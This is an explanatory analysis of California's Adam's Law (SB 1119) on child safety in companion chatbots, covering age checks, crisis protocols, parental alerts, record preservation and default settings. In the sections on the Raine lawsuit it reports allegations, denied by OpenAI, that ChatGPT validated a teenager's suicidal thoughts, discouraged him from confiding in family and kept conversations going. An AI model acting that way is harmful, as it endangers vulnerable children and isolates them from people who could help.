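# Crisis protocols and parental notification in California's Adam's Law (SB 1119)

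## What is Adam's Law, and whom does it cover?

Adam's Law (Senate Bill 1119, or SB 1119) is a California statute on the safety of children who use companion chatbots. These are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs over repeated interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026, and it became Chapter 190 of that year's statutes. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, lists Padilla and state Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks as the law's authors.

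The act adds a chapter on children's safety to the state's Business and Professions Code. Companies that let under-18s use their chatbots will have to adopt a crisis response protocol for suicide and self-harm, provide protective settings that only a parent can change, and follow limits on advertising and on what they do with children's data. The act also deletes part of SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, which has been in force since January 1, 2026. The bill changed a good deal in the legislature, and summaries from the early summer of 2026 describe duties that the signed version lacks. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the chaptered text, which is the version that binds companies.

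### Adam Raine and the lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco Superior Court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company. Another family had already sued Character.AI, which runs a companion app, and the judge in that case let most of the claims go ahead.

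According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model their son was using, fostered a psychological dependence in him, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and eventually gave him instructions and encouragement that contributed to his death. Their legal claims are wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. Fortune (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of the user's safety.

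These are all allegations. In a court filing that November, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied the central claim, that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

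The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot could refer a teenager to help a hundred times while the company's systems detected the danger and the conversation continued. If that is what happened, SB 243 would have changed little, because a referral is roughly all it requires. Adam's Law goes further. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline, or an equivalent service.

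The suit is still going, now as one of a group. Several other plaintiffs asked for their cases and the Raines' to proceed together, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, joined twelve cases into one coordinated proceeding, and paused them until a trial judge took over. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay".

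The group is likely to grow. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report four more private suits filed in San Francisco on October 14. The organization behind those suits expects them to join the proceeding. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in their own states the same day. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

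Adam's Law will not decide that question for the Raines, because its duties start in 2027, almost two years after Adam's death, and the family's claims rest on older law. The act does not affect such claims, since its duties and remedies add to those under other laws.

### What SB 243 already required

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued. Most of the law applies to users of any age. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the production of suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

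Operators also have some smaller duties. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, and warn them that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Starting July 1, 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of crisis referrals they issued and the protocols they use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

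For minors, SB 243 added three rules:

- The operator had to disclose that the user was talking to an AI, whether or not anyone would be misled.
- During continuing use, a notification at least every three hours had to remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot was not human.
- The operator had to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

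These rules protected only users the operator *knew* were minors, and SB 243 did not require operators to find out. A company that never asked its users' ages could have millions of teenagers on its service and be required to give the extra protections to very few of them.

Newsom vetoed a stricter companion bill, AB 1064, in 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for a July 1 hearing. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom promised to work on a new bill the following year. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure. They dropped it after other child-safety groups objected that the matter belonged in the legislature. SB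 1119 adopted that measure's framework, so OpenAI, the defendant in the Raine suit, indirectly helped shape Adam's Law.

### Which chatbots and which companies

Adam's Law borrows its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. The system must have a natural language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses", and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and by being able to sustain a relationship over many interactions. The definition leaves out three kinds of product:

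- bots used only for things like customer service, internal research, productivity or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants of the smart-speaker type, provided they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw an emotional response.

The statute names no products, so whether it covers a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT depends on the word "capable". In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) read the definition as a test of what a system can do. On their reading, a system is covered if it can recall a user's past interactions and meet that user's social needs when prompted, even if it was not designed for companionship. They conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

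The definition of a companion chatbot that the legislature enacted contains no marketing test. This weakens an argument that a company could make from the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), a June analysis that describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and simulated friendship. The exclusion for work tools also suggests that general assistants are covered, since it applies to bots used *only* for the listed purposes, and people use general assistants for both homework and company. It would also be strange if a law named after a ChatGPT user did not cover ChatGPT.

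An assistant that keeps no memory between conversations is a harder case. The definition lists sustaining a relationship over time as one of the ways a system meets social needs, but it is unclear whether a product that can't do this falls outside the definition. Eichen and Leong treat recall as necessary. On that reading, a company might try to avoid the law by removing memory from its product. Switching memory off for children, which the law requires as a default, would probably not be enough, because the system would still be able to remember.

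An operator is any person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The company need not be based in the state, and most of the duties have no size threshold, so they apply to a two-person start-up with a companion app as well as to OpenAI. However, companies with gross revenue under $500 million in the previous year are exempt from the independent audits until 2032. The definition of operator excludes colleges and universities that offer a chatbot exclusively in educational settings, and organizations that provide one exclusively to their own staff for work. A company that gives its employees an assistant and also sells it to the public is still an operator for the public version. The education exclusion covers only postsecondary institutions, so a high school that gives its pupils a general-purpose chatbot cannot rely on it.

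Adam's Law defines a child as anyone under 18, including emancipated minors. It does not count an emancipated minor's parents as parents, so an emancipated 17-year-old has no parent who can change the settings that only a parent may change.

### Finding out who is a child

SB 243's weakness was that it depended on what the operator knew. Section 21811 of the new law mostly fixes this by requiring every operator either to determine each user's age or to give all users the protections meant for children.

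An operator that chooses to determine age has to start with a signal from the user's device. Another California statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems to collect a user's age during account setup. When the user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request the age signal, which places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Eichen and Leong point out that the statute then treats the developer as actually knowing the user's age range, so the developer can't use ignorance as a defense. The brackets suit Adam's Law quite well because a few of its rules on memory and parental controls change at 16.

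The signal will often be missing, for example when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser. The operator must then apply the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The state's Attorney General proposed regulations in May 2026 on what satisfies that standard, and was due to finish them by the end of the year. According to Eichen and Leong's summary, the proposal allows government identification, age estimation from a facial image, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. It rejects self-declaration and a line in the terms of service saying that users must be 18.

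The same 14-year-old may face different age checks on a phone and on a laptop. On a phone, the app receives the user's age bracket from the operating system without asking the user. In a laptop browser, if the user has no account that already carries that signal, the company may ask for a face scan or an ID. The phone method is better for privacy, but it is only as accurate as the age entered at setup, which may not have been verified. A child using a parent's phone would presumably be treated as an adult.

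Operators can instead skip age determination and treat every user as a child. This may be the simpler option for a small service with few adult users. Everyone would get the children's safeguards and the default settings, which include a two-hour daily limit, and the operator could not change those settings for a particular user without "actual knowledge" that the user is not a child. An adult who wants more than two hours a day would therefore still have to establish their age. App operators have to request the age signal under the Digital Age Assurance Act whichever option they choose, so in practice treating all users as children matters mainly on the web. Few general-purpose services seem likely to do it.

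It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the act. Most of the duties apply only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined", and an operator that treats everyone as a child never determines anyone's age. Section 21811, however, extends the design safeguards and the advertising and data rules to all of that operator's users. It is less clear whether the operator must also carry out the risk assessments and audits. A court would probably require them, because the operator plainly admits children and the opposite reading would reward it for not checking users' ages.

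Many other state chatbot laws still work the way SB 243 did, with protections for minors that begin when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law goes further and, like Adam's Law, requires age estimation. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states.

#### Operators that bar children

A company that actually keeps children off its service avoids most of Adam's Law, including the crisis protocol for children, the default settings, the risk assessment and the audits. It must still determine users' ages under section 21811 and publish a high-level description of how it does so, which it must keep accurate. Public prosecutors can seek penalties if it fails to meet these requirements. SB 243 also still applies, so even an adults-only service needs a published suicide and self-harm protocol for its users.

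This gives companies some reason to exclude teenagers rather than build for them. A company has to check ages either way, unless it treats everyone as a child, and building for teenagers takes additional work.

### When the duties start, and a gap in early 2027

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the sections with most of the substance have their own, later date.

| Date | What begins or ends |
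|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The age choice in section 21811 and the enforcement provisions begin. SB 243's three rules for known minors end. |
| July 1, 2027 | Section 21812 begins (risk assessment, safety policy, crisis protocol, default settings and other safeguards), along with section 21812.5 (notice to parents and record-keeping after serious incidents) and section 21813 (advertising, data and manipulative design). SB 243's annual reports also start. |
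| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for operators to test their safety features with children and parents, and for the Attorney General to open a public complaints system. |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audit of chatbots already on the market, for operators above the revenue threshold. |

The staggered dates do not fit together well. From January, an operator must either determine users' ages or apply the protections in sections 21812 and 21813 to everybody, but those sections do not operate until July. The law could equally be read as requiring an operator that chooses the second option to apply the protections six months early, or as giving it nothing to apply until July. An operator that determines ages will learn in January which users are children, but Adam's Law will require it to do almost nothing with that information until July.

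The deletion from SB 243 is more serious. Section 1 of the act rewrites the part of SB 243 that contained the three rules for known minors and omits those rules. Section 1 has no delayed date, so the rules lapse on January 1, 2027. Their replacements, all in section 21812, are a periodic notice that the child is talking to an AI, usage reminders, and measures against sexual content. On the face of the text, from January 1 to June 30, 2027, neither law requires break reminders for children, an AI disclosure made specifically to them, or measures against sexually explicit output. The act has no transitional clause to cover those months, though another statute from the same session could still do so.

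It may well be an accident. TechNet, a trade association, had complained to the Assembly's privacy committee that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the committee's summary of the June draft lists no repeal of the older rules. A late amendment that removed the duplication without setting a matching date would produce this result, though nothing in the enacted text confirms that this happened.

The gap has a limited effect on protections against suicide and self-harm. SB 243's protocol covers every user, including children, and stays in force throughout. So do the crisis referral, the general notice that the chatbot is not human, the warning that these products may not suit some minors, and the right to sue. Companies that have already built break reminders and content filters for minors have little reason to remove them for half a year, especially while the San Francisco cases are pending.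 But until July 2027, a child in crisis has the same statutory protection as an adult, which is a protocol and a referral. Neither law requires companies to alert a parent or connect the child directly to a helpline before then.

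## What must a chatbot company do when a child raises suicide or self-harm?

From July 1, 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbot must refer a child who raises suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must also alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline. Because the operator can choose the helpline, it never has to alert a parent at this stage, but it may have to notify one later if it knows the child has died or seriously self-harmed.

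The chaptered text of SB 1119, as reproduced by GovBuddy, does not require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although earlier drafts included a duty of that kind for linked accounts. Some press coverage suggested otherwise. On the day Newsom signed the bill, Lecher (2026) wrote in the CalMatters article *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that an operator "will be required to alert parents" in such cases. A parent who relies on the coverage could wrongly assume that their child is fine because the company hasn't contacted them.

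### The written protocol and the referral

Section 21812(d)(1) requires the operator to have a "documented crisis response protocol". The operator must also include a high-level description of the protocol in the child safety policy on its website. That description could be quite general. SB 243, the older law, requires operators to publish "details", so parents may learn more from that disclosure than from the one SB 1119 requires.

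The protocol's stated purpose is to mitigate any "material risk" that the chatbot will generate a statement promoting suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a child. That purpose concerns the chatbot's output, but the specific duties listed under it mostly concern the child's state and apply even when every reply has been harmless. The list opens with "including, but not limited to", so performing every listed duty may not be enough. For example, if a company's tests showed that its chatbot reliably referred children to a hotline but started to agree with their hopelessness late in long conversations, the company would still have to fix those late replies.

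The list begins with "timely in-service support" that gives a clear referral to an appropriate crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. "In-service" presumably means inside the product, so a help page that the child has to find or an email the next morning would not be enough.

"Support" suggests more than a phone number, but other parts of section 21812 limit what a chatbot can offer. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health (with an exception for regulated medical devices), encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or an "appropriate adult". A compliant reply would probably be short and kind, take the child seriously, urge them to talk to a person, and give them the hotline number. A long counseling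 session would be risky for the company even if it started with a referral.

SB 1119 doesn't say when the operator must make the referral. An earlier draft required it when the operator found that the child had expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, but the legislature deleted that condition, as the marked-up versions in CalMatters' bill database show. Read literally, the bill might require operators to provide a referral to every child at all times, which a permanent link in the corner of the screen would satisfy. That link won't be enough in practice, because SB 243 still requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts. One protocol can satisfy both laws if it responds to what the child types.

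The deletion could still matter in a lawsuit. If an operator's system missed the signs and the child got no referral, the operator can't defend itself by saying it never found the child to be at risk.

### What counts as a credible and imminent threat

An operator faces the choice between a parent and a helpline only if it "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The act does not define "credible", "imminent" or "self-harm", though it defines sixteen other terms. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adopt regulations to carry out the chapter, but the enacted text omits that power. Operators will therefore have to define these words in their own protocols, and courts may later disagree with their definitions.

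In ordinary use, "credible" would exclude song lyrics, fiction and obvious jokes. "Imminent" is harder to apply. A child who seems determined to act next month is in serious danger, but a company could reasonably say that the threat is not imminent yet, and until it is, the law requires only the referral. "Self-harm" is broad. This provision does not limit it to serious self-harm, so a company that expects a child to injure themselves tonight, without intending to die, has the same duty as one that expects a suicide attempt.

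Another California chatbot bill used a "credible crisis expression" as its trigger, defined as a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, according to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists. A company could apply this definition more easily and consistently because it depends on the user's words, but would have to apply it to many more children because a desire is enough.

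The same bill defined a "crisis interruption pause", in which the chatbot stops replying to interrupt the user's rumination and encourage them to turn to people. Adam's Law has no equivalent, so an operator that has found an imminent threat can let the conversation continue and still comply with the law. The Raines accuse OpenAI of something close to letting such a conversation continue.

Because the duty depends on what an operator "determines", an operator that honestly misses an imminent threat doesn't breach this provision. The previous draft covered an operator that "knows or should know" about a child's conversations on suicide, but the final amendments of August 28 removed those words. An operator could hardly escape the duty by never looking, though, because a protocol with no way of finding imminent threats would not really implement what section 21812 requires.

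It is also unclear whether software can make the determination. If an automated classifier flags a conversation at 11 p.m. and an employee reads it at 8 a.m., the company may argue that it determined nothing until the morning. But the law does not require human review, and if the company's system sends alerts or shows helpline buttons automatically, a court would probably treat the flag as the company's own determination. Companies that send every flag to a human reviewer have a better argument for the delay, even though children using their chatbots may wait longest for help.

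### The choice between a parent and a helpline

Once the operator has found a credible and imminent threat, it must take "at least one" of these actions:

- If the child's account is connected to a parent's account, notify the parent as soon as practicable, provided that doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notification.
- Deploy a mechanism that gives the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, or that can connect the child to a helpline provider directly through the child's device.

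A plaintiff would have a weak argument that the alert to parents is compulsory for every linked account. The item on parents does contain its own "shall", but reading it that way would make the words "at least one" pointless for those accounts. The August 28 amendments also replaced a duty to notify the parent with both "at least one" and the helpline option, which suggests that the legislature meant to create an alternative. Eichen and Leong likewise read the provision as an either-or.

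Some states allow professionals less discretion. The Colorado General Assembly's *Youth Mental Health Education And Suicide Prevention* summarizes an act that requires a mental health professional to notify a parent when a minor communicates a "clear and imminent threat" of suicide. The summary mentions no helpline alternative. The comparison is not entirely fair to California, because a therapist has met the patient and may know something about the family, while a chatbot company may know little more than an age bracket and an email address. Still, the company in this situation has already concluded that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, and it can contact a parent through the parent's account.

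#### How the helpline option differs from a referral

A referral can be just a phone number on the screen. "Streamlined access" to "connect directly" seems to mean that the child can reach the helpline in one step, such as by pressing a button that opens a call or text to 988, or on a laptop, perhaps a web chat. The child still has to press the button, and the operator doesn't have to check whether they did or stay with them until someone answers.

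Many companies will presumably put such a button in their ordinary referral, since it is easy to build and better than a phone number alone. The stronger duty then adds very little, because these companies can show the same button again when a threat becomes imminent. Under the enacted text, an operator could repeatedly refer a child to help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine, and never tell a linked parent. It would still comply as long as it gave the child a direct connection to a helpline once it had found an imminent threat.

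The parental alert requirement is almost as easy to satisfy technically. The act does not specify what the alert must contain, so a company could send a parent the relevant messages or just a line asking them to check on their child. The company must send the alert "as soon as practicable," a standard that replaced the fixed deadline in earlier drafts. A push notification to a sleeping parent would probably count. Whatever the alert contains, the company has no duty to contact emergency services, even if it knows where the child is.

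### When an alert could endanger the child

The operator can rely on a parental alert only if the alert does not "risk a threat of serious harm to the child". Because the phrase combines "risk" and "threat", on a literal reading even a small chance of a threat is enough reason to withhold the alert. The act does not define serious harm. The term surely covers violence, and it could cover a parent throwing a teenager out of the house. It is less clear whether it covers harsh punishment or humiliation.

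The act also has no procedure for assessing the danger. By contrast, California's rules on school suicide protocols, available on the legal research site Counsel Stack, require a process that police officers should follow to assess whether notifying a parent would endanger the pupil. If no trained employee is available, the protocol must identify outside help, such as mobile crisis units, 988 services or other mental health professionals. So the people making the judgment can usually talk to the pupil, whereas a chatbot company will often have only a transcript and may have to rely on an automated system to decide within seconds.

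The exception adds no legal risk for a cautious operator, because the helpline is always available. If the parent may be dangerous, the operator can connect the child to 988 without alerting the parent. An operator that had planned to rely on parental alerts alone also needs to build the helpline connection, because an alert that endangers the child probably wouldn't count as compliance.

#### What the child learns about alerts

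An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child that it is doing so. The school rules contain the same duty. Adam's Law does not specify which message must come first. Telling the child first gives them a chance to object that the parent is violent, but it delays the alert.

The company must also give children with linked accounts a clear, age-appropriate disclosure that it may notify a parent if the chatbot detects content or behavior indicating potential risks to their "safety or well-being". The act doesn't specify when this disclosure must appear, but the obvious time is when the family links the accounts.

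The disclosure is much broader than the alert duty. It covers potential risks to a child's well-being, which could include bullying or drinking, whereas the crisis provision covers only imminent suicide or self-harm. An operator that always uses the helpline must still warn linked children that it may contact a parent. The warning would be accurate, because the operator can alert parents about lesser risks, and the act's data rules let it share a child's information to protect user safety. But a child or parent who reads the disclosure would reasonably expect alerts that may never go out.

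### Duties after an alert, a death or serious self-harm

Section 21812.5 applies if the operator has "provided notice" under the imminent-threat provision, or if it knows that a child user has died or engaged in serious self-harm. The operator must then do two things as soon as practicable:

- notify a parent, if practicable, unless it has already provided notice under the imminent-threat provision;
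- preserve, for at least three years and in a usable and exportable form, any record of the child's conversations that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm.

The operator may not delete the child's account while it is associated with a preserved record. The ban has no exception for a child or parent who asks for deletion. The section does not give the family the records automatically. To see the conversations, parents have to make a verifiable request for their child's personal information under California's existing privacy law, which the section still allows.

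An earlier draft would have made operators keep every conversation with a child for as long as the chatbot was on the market, plus ten years. The legislature was probably right to drop that requirement, which would have created an enormous archive of children's private conversations. The weakness of the narrower duty is that it starts only after the alert or the harm. If a company routinely deletes conversations after 30 days, older ones that might explain how the child reached that point may already be gone.

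#### Does choosing the helpline trigger preservation?

The preservation duty probably does not apply to an operator that shows a child a 988 helpline button but does not alert a parent. The duty applies to an operator that has "provided notice pursuant to subparagraph (B)", and subparagraph (B) contains both the parental alert and the helpline option. Alerting a parent is plainly notice, but showing a child the button is not notice in any ordinary sense.

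A plaintiff could reply that the drafters cited all of subparagraph (B) when they could have cited only the clause on parents, and that the records matter just as much when the company chose the helpline. But the next line requires the operator to notify a parent after a death or serious self-harm only if it has not yet provided notice under the same subparagraph. If a helpline button counted as notice, a company that had shown the button to a child who then died would have no duty under this section to tell the parents anything. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted that. The phrase makes more sense if it refers only to the parental alert, in which case the helpline route does not trigger record preservation.

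The record-keeping rules create a bad incentive, because a company that does more for the family takes on more legal risk. If a company alerts a parent, it must keep the relevant conversations for three years in a form that a plaintiff's lawyer can use. If it shows the child a button instead, it can delete them on its normal schedule, unless it learns of a death or serious self-harm or has to keep them as evidence for litigation. Companies can avoid this problem by preserving records after every imminent threat, and careful ones may well do so.

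A company that has alerted a parent once may also be excused from alerting them about a later crisis. Suppose a company alerts a mother in March about an imminent threat, and in September it learns that her son has seriously self-harmed. Read literally, section 21812.5 does not require the company to tell her, because it has already given notice. A court could avoid this result by reading the section to mean notice about the same crisis, but the text doesn't contain that limit.

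#### How must the operator know?

The trigger for deaths and serious self-harm is badly drafted. It covers an operator that knows of the event "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot", which could describe either how the operator found out or why the child came to harm.

If they describe how the operator found out, the section will rarely apply to deaths, since a child who has died cannot tell the chatbot. If they describe the cause, an operator would have no duty under the section until it accepted that its product had led to the harm. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, which suggests that companies would rarely accept this.

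The drafting history slightly favors reading the words as describing how the operator found out about the harm. The previous version covered an operator that had "reason to know" of the harm, including where a child's conversations indicated a risk of self-harm and the account then became inactive. The August 28 amendments cut this down to the present wording, which seems to be a remnant of it. But on this reading, a phone call from a bereaved father would not trigger the section, because he is not the chatbot's user. A court might well prefer a looser reading that covers any death or serious self-harm connected to the conversations.

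### Five cases

#### Passing suicidal thoughts

If a 14-year-old complaining about exams says that she sometimes wishes she were dead, and then goes back to talking about exams, the operator must give her a referral under both SB 243 and Adam's Law. Nothing suggests that she is about to act, so the operator does not have to connect her directly to a helpline, alert her parents, or preserve the conversation.

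If she makes similar remarks every night for a month, the operator may reach a different conclusion about the threat. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot's memory is off by default for children, but the law's definition of memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so the operator is allowed to keep track of the pattern. The act doesn't expressly require this, and a company that assesses each conversation separately could treat every remark as a passing one and never identify a threat.

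#### An imminent threat with a linked account

A 15-year-old tells a chatbot that he is going to end his life tonight, and the company's system treats the threat as credible. His account is linked to his mother's. The company could comply with SB 1119 by texting his mother, telling him that it has done so, and preserving the relevant conversations for three years. It could also comply by showing him a button that calls 988, without notifying his mother or keeping any records beyond its usual ones.

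If the boy ignores the button and keeps typing, the company that chose the helpline may have to make new determinations, and it could satisfy the law each time by showing him the button again. A company is also free to alert the mother and connect him to 988 at the same time, which would seem the natural design for most families.

#### An imminent threat without a linked account

If the same boy has no linked account, only the helpline option satisfies the law. The company may have his mother's email address from a payment record, but it has no duty to write to her because the alert provision covers only connected accounts. An emancipated 17-year-old is always in this position, having no parent under the act. Operators must promote their parental controls, which may persuade more families to link accounts, but a child can use the chatbot without a linked account.

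The lack of a link between the accounts matters less if the boy survives a serious suicide attempt and the company knows about it. Section 21812.5 then requires the company to notify "a parent" if practicable, whether or not the accounts are linked. The email address in the payment record might make notice practicable, so the company could have to write to the mother after the attempt even though it had no duty to do so before.

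#### A child who says a parent is abusive

If a 16-year-old in immediate danger tells the chatbot that his father, whose account is linked, beats him, the operator should not alert the father and must give the boy a helpline connection. The operator doesn't have to verify what he says, since the exception to parental notification depends on risk, not proof. Some teenagers will invent abuse to prevent an alert, but believing them does not put the company at a legal disadvantage. The act also makes clear that its content rules do not stop a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information or resources about abuse.

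An automated system may have alerted the father before the boy mentions the beatings. A company could reduce this risk by asking the child whether it is safe to contact the parent, or by checking earlier conversations for signs of abuse, but the act requires neither step.

Adam's Law also does not require the chatbot company to notify anyone in the father's place, whether social services, a school or the boy's other parent. If the boy does not use the helpline, the law does not ensure that any adult learns of the danger. A Virginia statute on a similar problem in schools requires licensed staff to contact a parent as soon as practicable if they have reason to believe that a student is at imminent risk of suicide, and it provides for notice to social services where parental abuse or neglect is involved (Virginia General Assembly, 2025).

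The problem is worse after an attempt, because the exception for serious harm is in the imminent-threat provision and section 21812.5 does not repeat it. If the boy survives a serious attempt and describes it to the chatbot, the operator must notify "a parent" if practicable, even when the only parent it can reach is the father. The operator could notify the mother if it can find her, or argue that a dangerous notice is not "practicable". That argument stretches the word, but a court would probably accept it rather than penalize an operator for refusing to inform an abuser.

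#### An operator that learns of an attempt afterwards

A 13-year-old returns to a chatbot after a week away and writes that she tried to end her life and has been in the hospital. The operator has to consider whether she is still in imminent danger. If she is, it again has to choose between a parent and a helpline. Section 21812.5 probably applies as well, because the information came from her own conversation. Under that section, the company must notify a parent if practicable, keep the relevant conversations for three years and leave her account in place. Her parents presumably know about the hospital but may not know that she had been talking to a chatbot about suicide, and the act does not specify that the notice must mention those conversations.

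The company might argue that it does not "know" about a suicide attempt if the child told only the chatbot and no employee read the message. The final amendments removed "has reason to know" from this section, which helps that argument. The argument is stronger for a past attempt than for an imminent threat, because section 21812 requires a protocol for imminent threats, while no provision requires operators to search for past attempts. The company could also argue that an attempt that left no physical injury was not "serious self-harm", another term the act does not define, but few courts would be likely to agree.

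Now suppose that the girl never mentions the attempt, but her aunt reports it through the public channel that the act requires operators to run for third-party reports of child-safety incidents. The company would then know about the attempt, but not from the girl's conversations, so on the stricter reading of section 21812.5 it would not have to notify her parents or preserve anything. Doing neither would be unwise, because the aunt's report makes a lawsuit foreseeable, and the company would find it very hard to explain why it deleted the conversations after receiving the report.

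## Must parents be told when a child disables a safety setting?

Adam's Law does not require a company to tell parents when a child disables a safety setting, because the child is not supposed to be able to disable the main ones. In the chaptered text that GovBuddy reproduces, section 21812(d)(3) requires four protective default settings that only a parent can change.

The enacted law does not require that parents be notified when a child disables a safety setting. The June draft, SB 1119 as amended on June 25, 2026, included that requirement, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill. The enacted text mentions alerts to parents only about a child's safety or death. The New York Times incorrectly reported at the signing that the law requires notifications if children disable safety settings.

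### How the notice clause came and went

The clause predates the bill. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), the ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in January, would have required "timely notice" to a linked parent when a child modified or disabled a privacy, safety or parental control setting that the parent had enabled or configured. This duty would have applied only "if such modification is permitted by the system design". Companies would have had to give parents tools to control memory, time limits and the use of a child's data for training, but they could have let the child undo the parent's choices. Notice made sense in that design because the parent might otherwise never find out.

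SB 1119 was stricter. Its March 25 version already had default settings that only a parent could change, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for an April hearing. By June the bill combined the two designs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), written for the July 1 hearing, lists both parent-only defaults and a duty to give a parent "prompt notice" if the child modified or disabled a parental control. The June draft's parental controls overlapped with the locked defaults but also included other settings, such as preferences for how the chatbot interacts with the child.

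The Assembly removed the clause in August through one of two floor amendments. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists no amendments in July and two in August, on August 17 and August 28. Both came after the bill's last committee vote on August 13, and the Assembly passed the bill on August 31.

The official digests of the successive versions, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, give no reason, and neither does the statement that the Office of Senator Steve Padilla issued when the bill passed. Industry pressure is possible, but there is little sign of it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter on behalf of five trade groups, complained that the default settings and parental controls were prescriptive and lacked clear standards, but did not mention the notice clause. In the objections that the Assembly committee printed, TechNet attacked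 the fixed time limits but did not mention the clause either.

More likely, the notice clause looked redundant, because there is no change to report if a child can't change a setting. The enacted text also reduced the parental controls required of operators to two: a way to adjust the defaults and, for children under 16, a way to disable access. The clause would therefore have covered much less, although it would still have mattered when a child unlinked the accounts.

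A parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, doesn't show what the law requires on this point because it never went through the August changes. Legislators last amended it on June 17, and the Senate moved it to the inactive file on August 30 at Padilla's request, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

### The four default settings

The operator must turn these settings on by default for every child user. Between June and the final text, the legislature loosened the rule on memory, tightened the rule on notifications and left the time limits unchanged.

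| | June draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off, with conversations deleted within 48 hours, unless a parent consents to memory | Off, with a special rule for ages 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all hours |
| One continuous session | One hour | One hour |
| Total per day | Two hours | Two hours |
| Notice to a parent if the child changes a control | Required | Not required |

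#### Memory

Persistent conversational memory is a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. The definition excludes safety information and anything the chatbot needs to identify the user, maintain the device's configuration or apply the user's preferences, including educational settings. So a chatbot could still remember that a girl wants math explained at a ninth-grade level, but not that she quarreled with her best friend last week.

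Even if a parent sees that memory is off, the company can still store the child's conversations. The June draft's "ephemeral mode" would have required operators to delete them permanently within 48 hours. The enacted text restricts only their use in later conversations. This is worse for the child's privacy, but the records are more likely to exist if something goes wrong.

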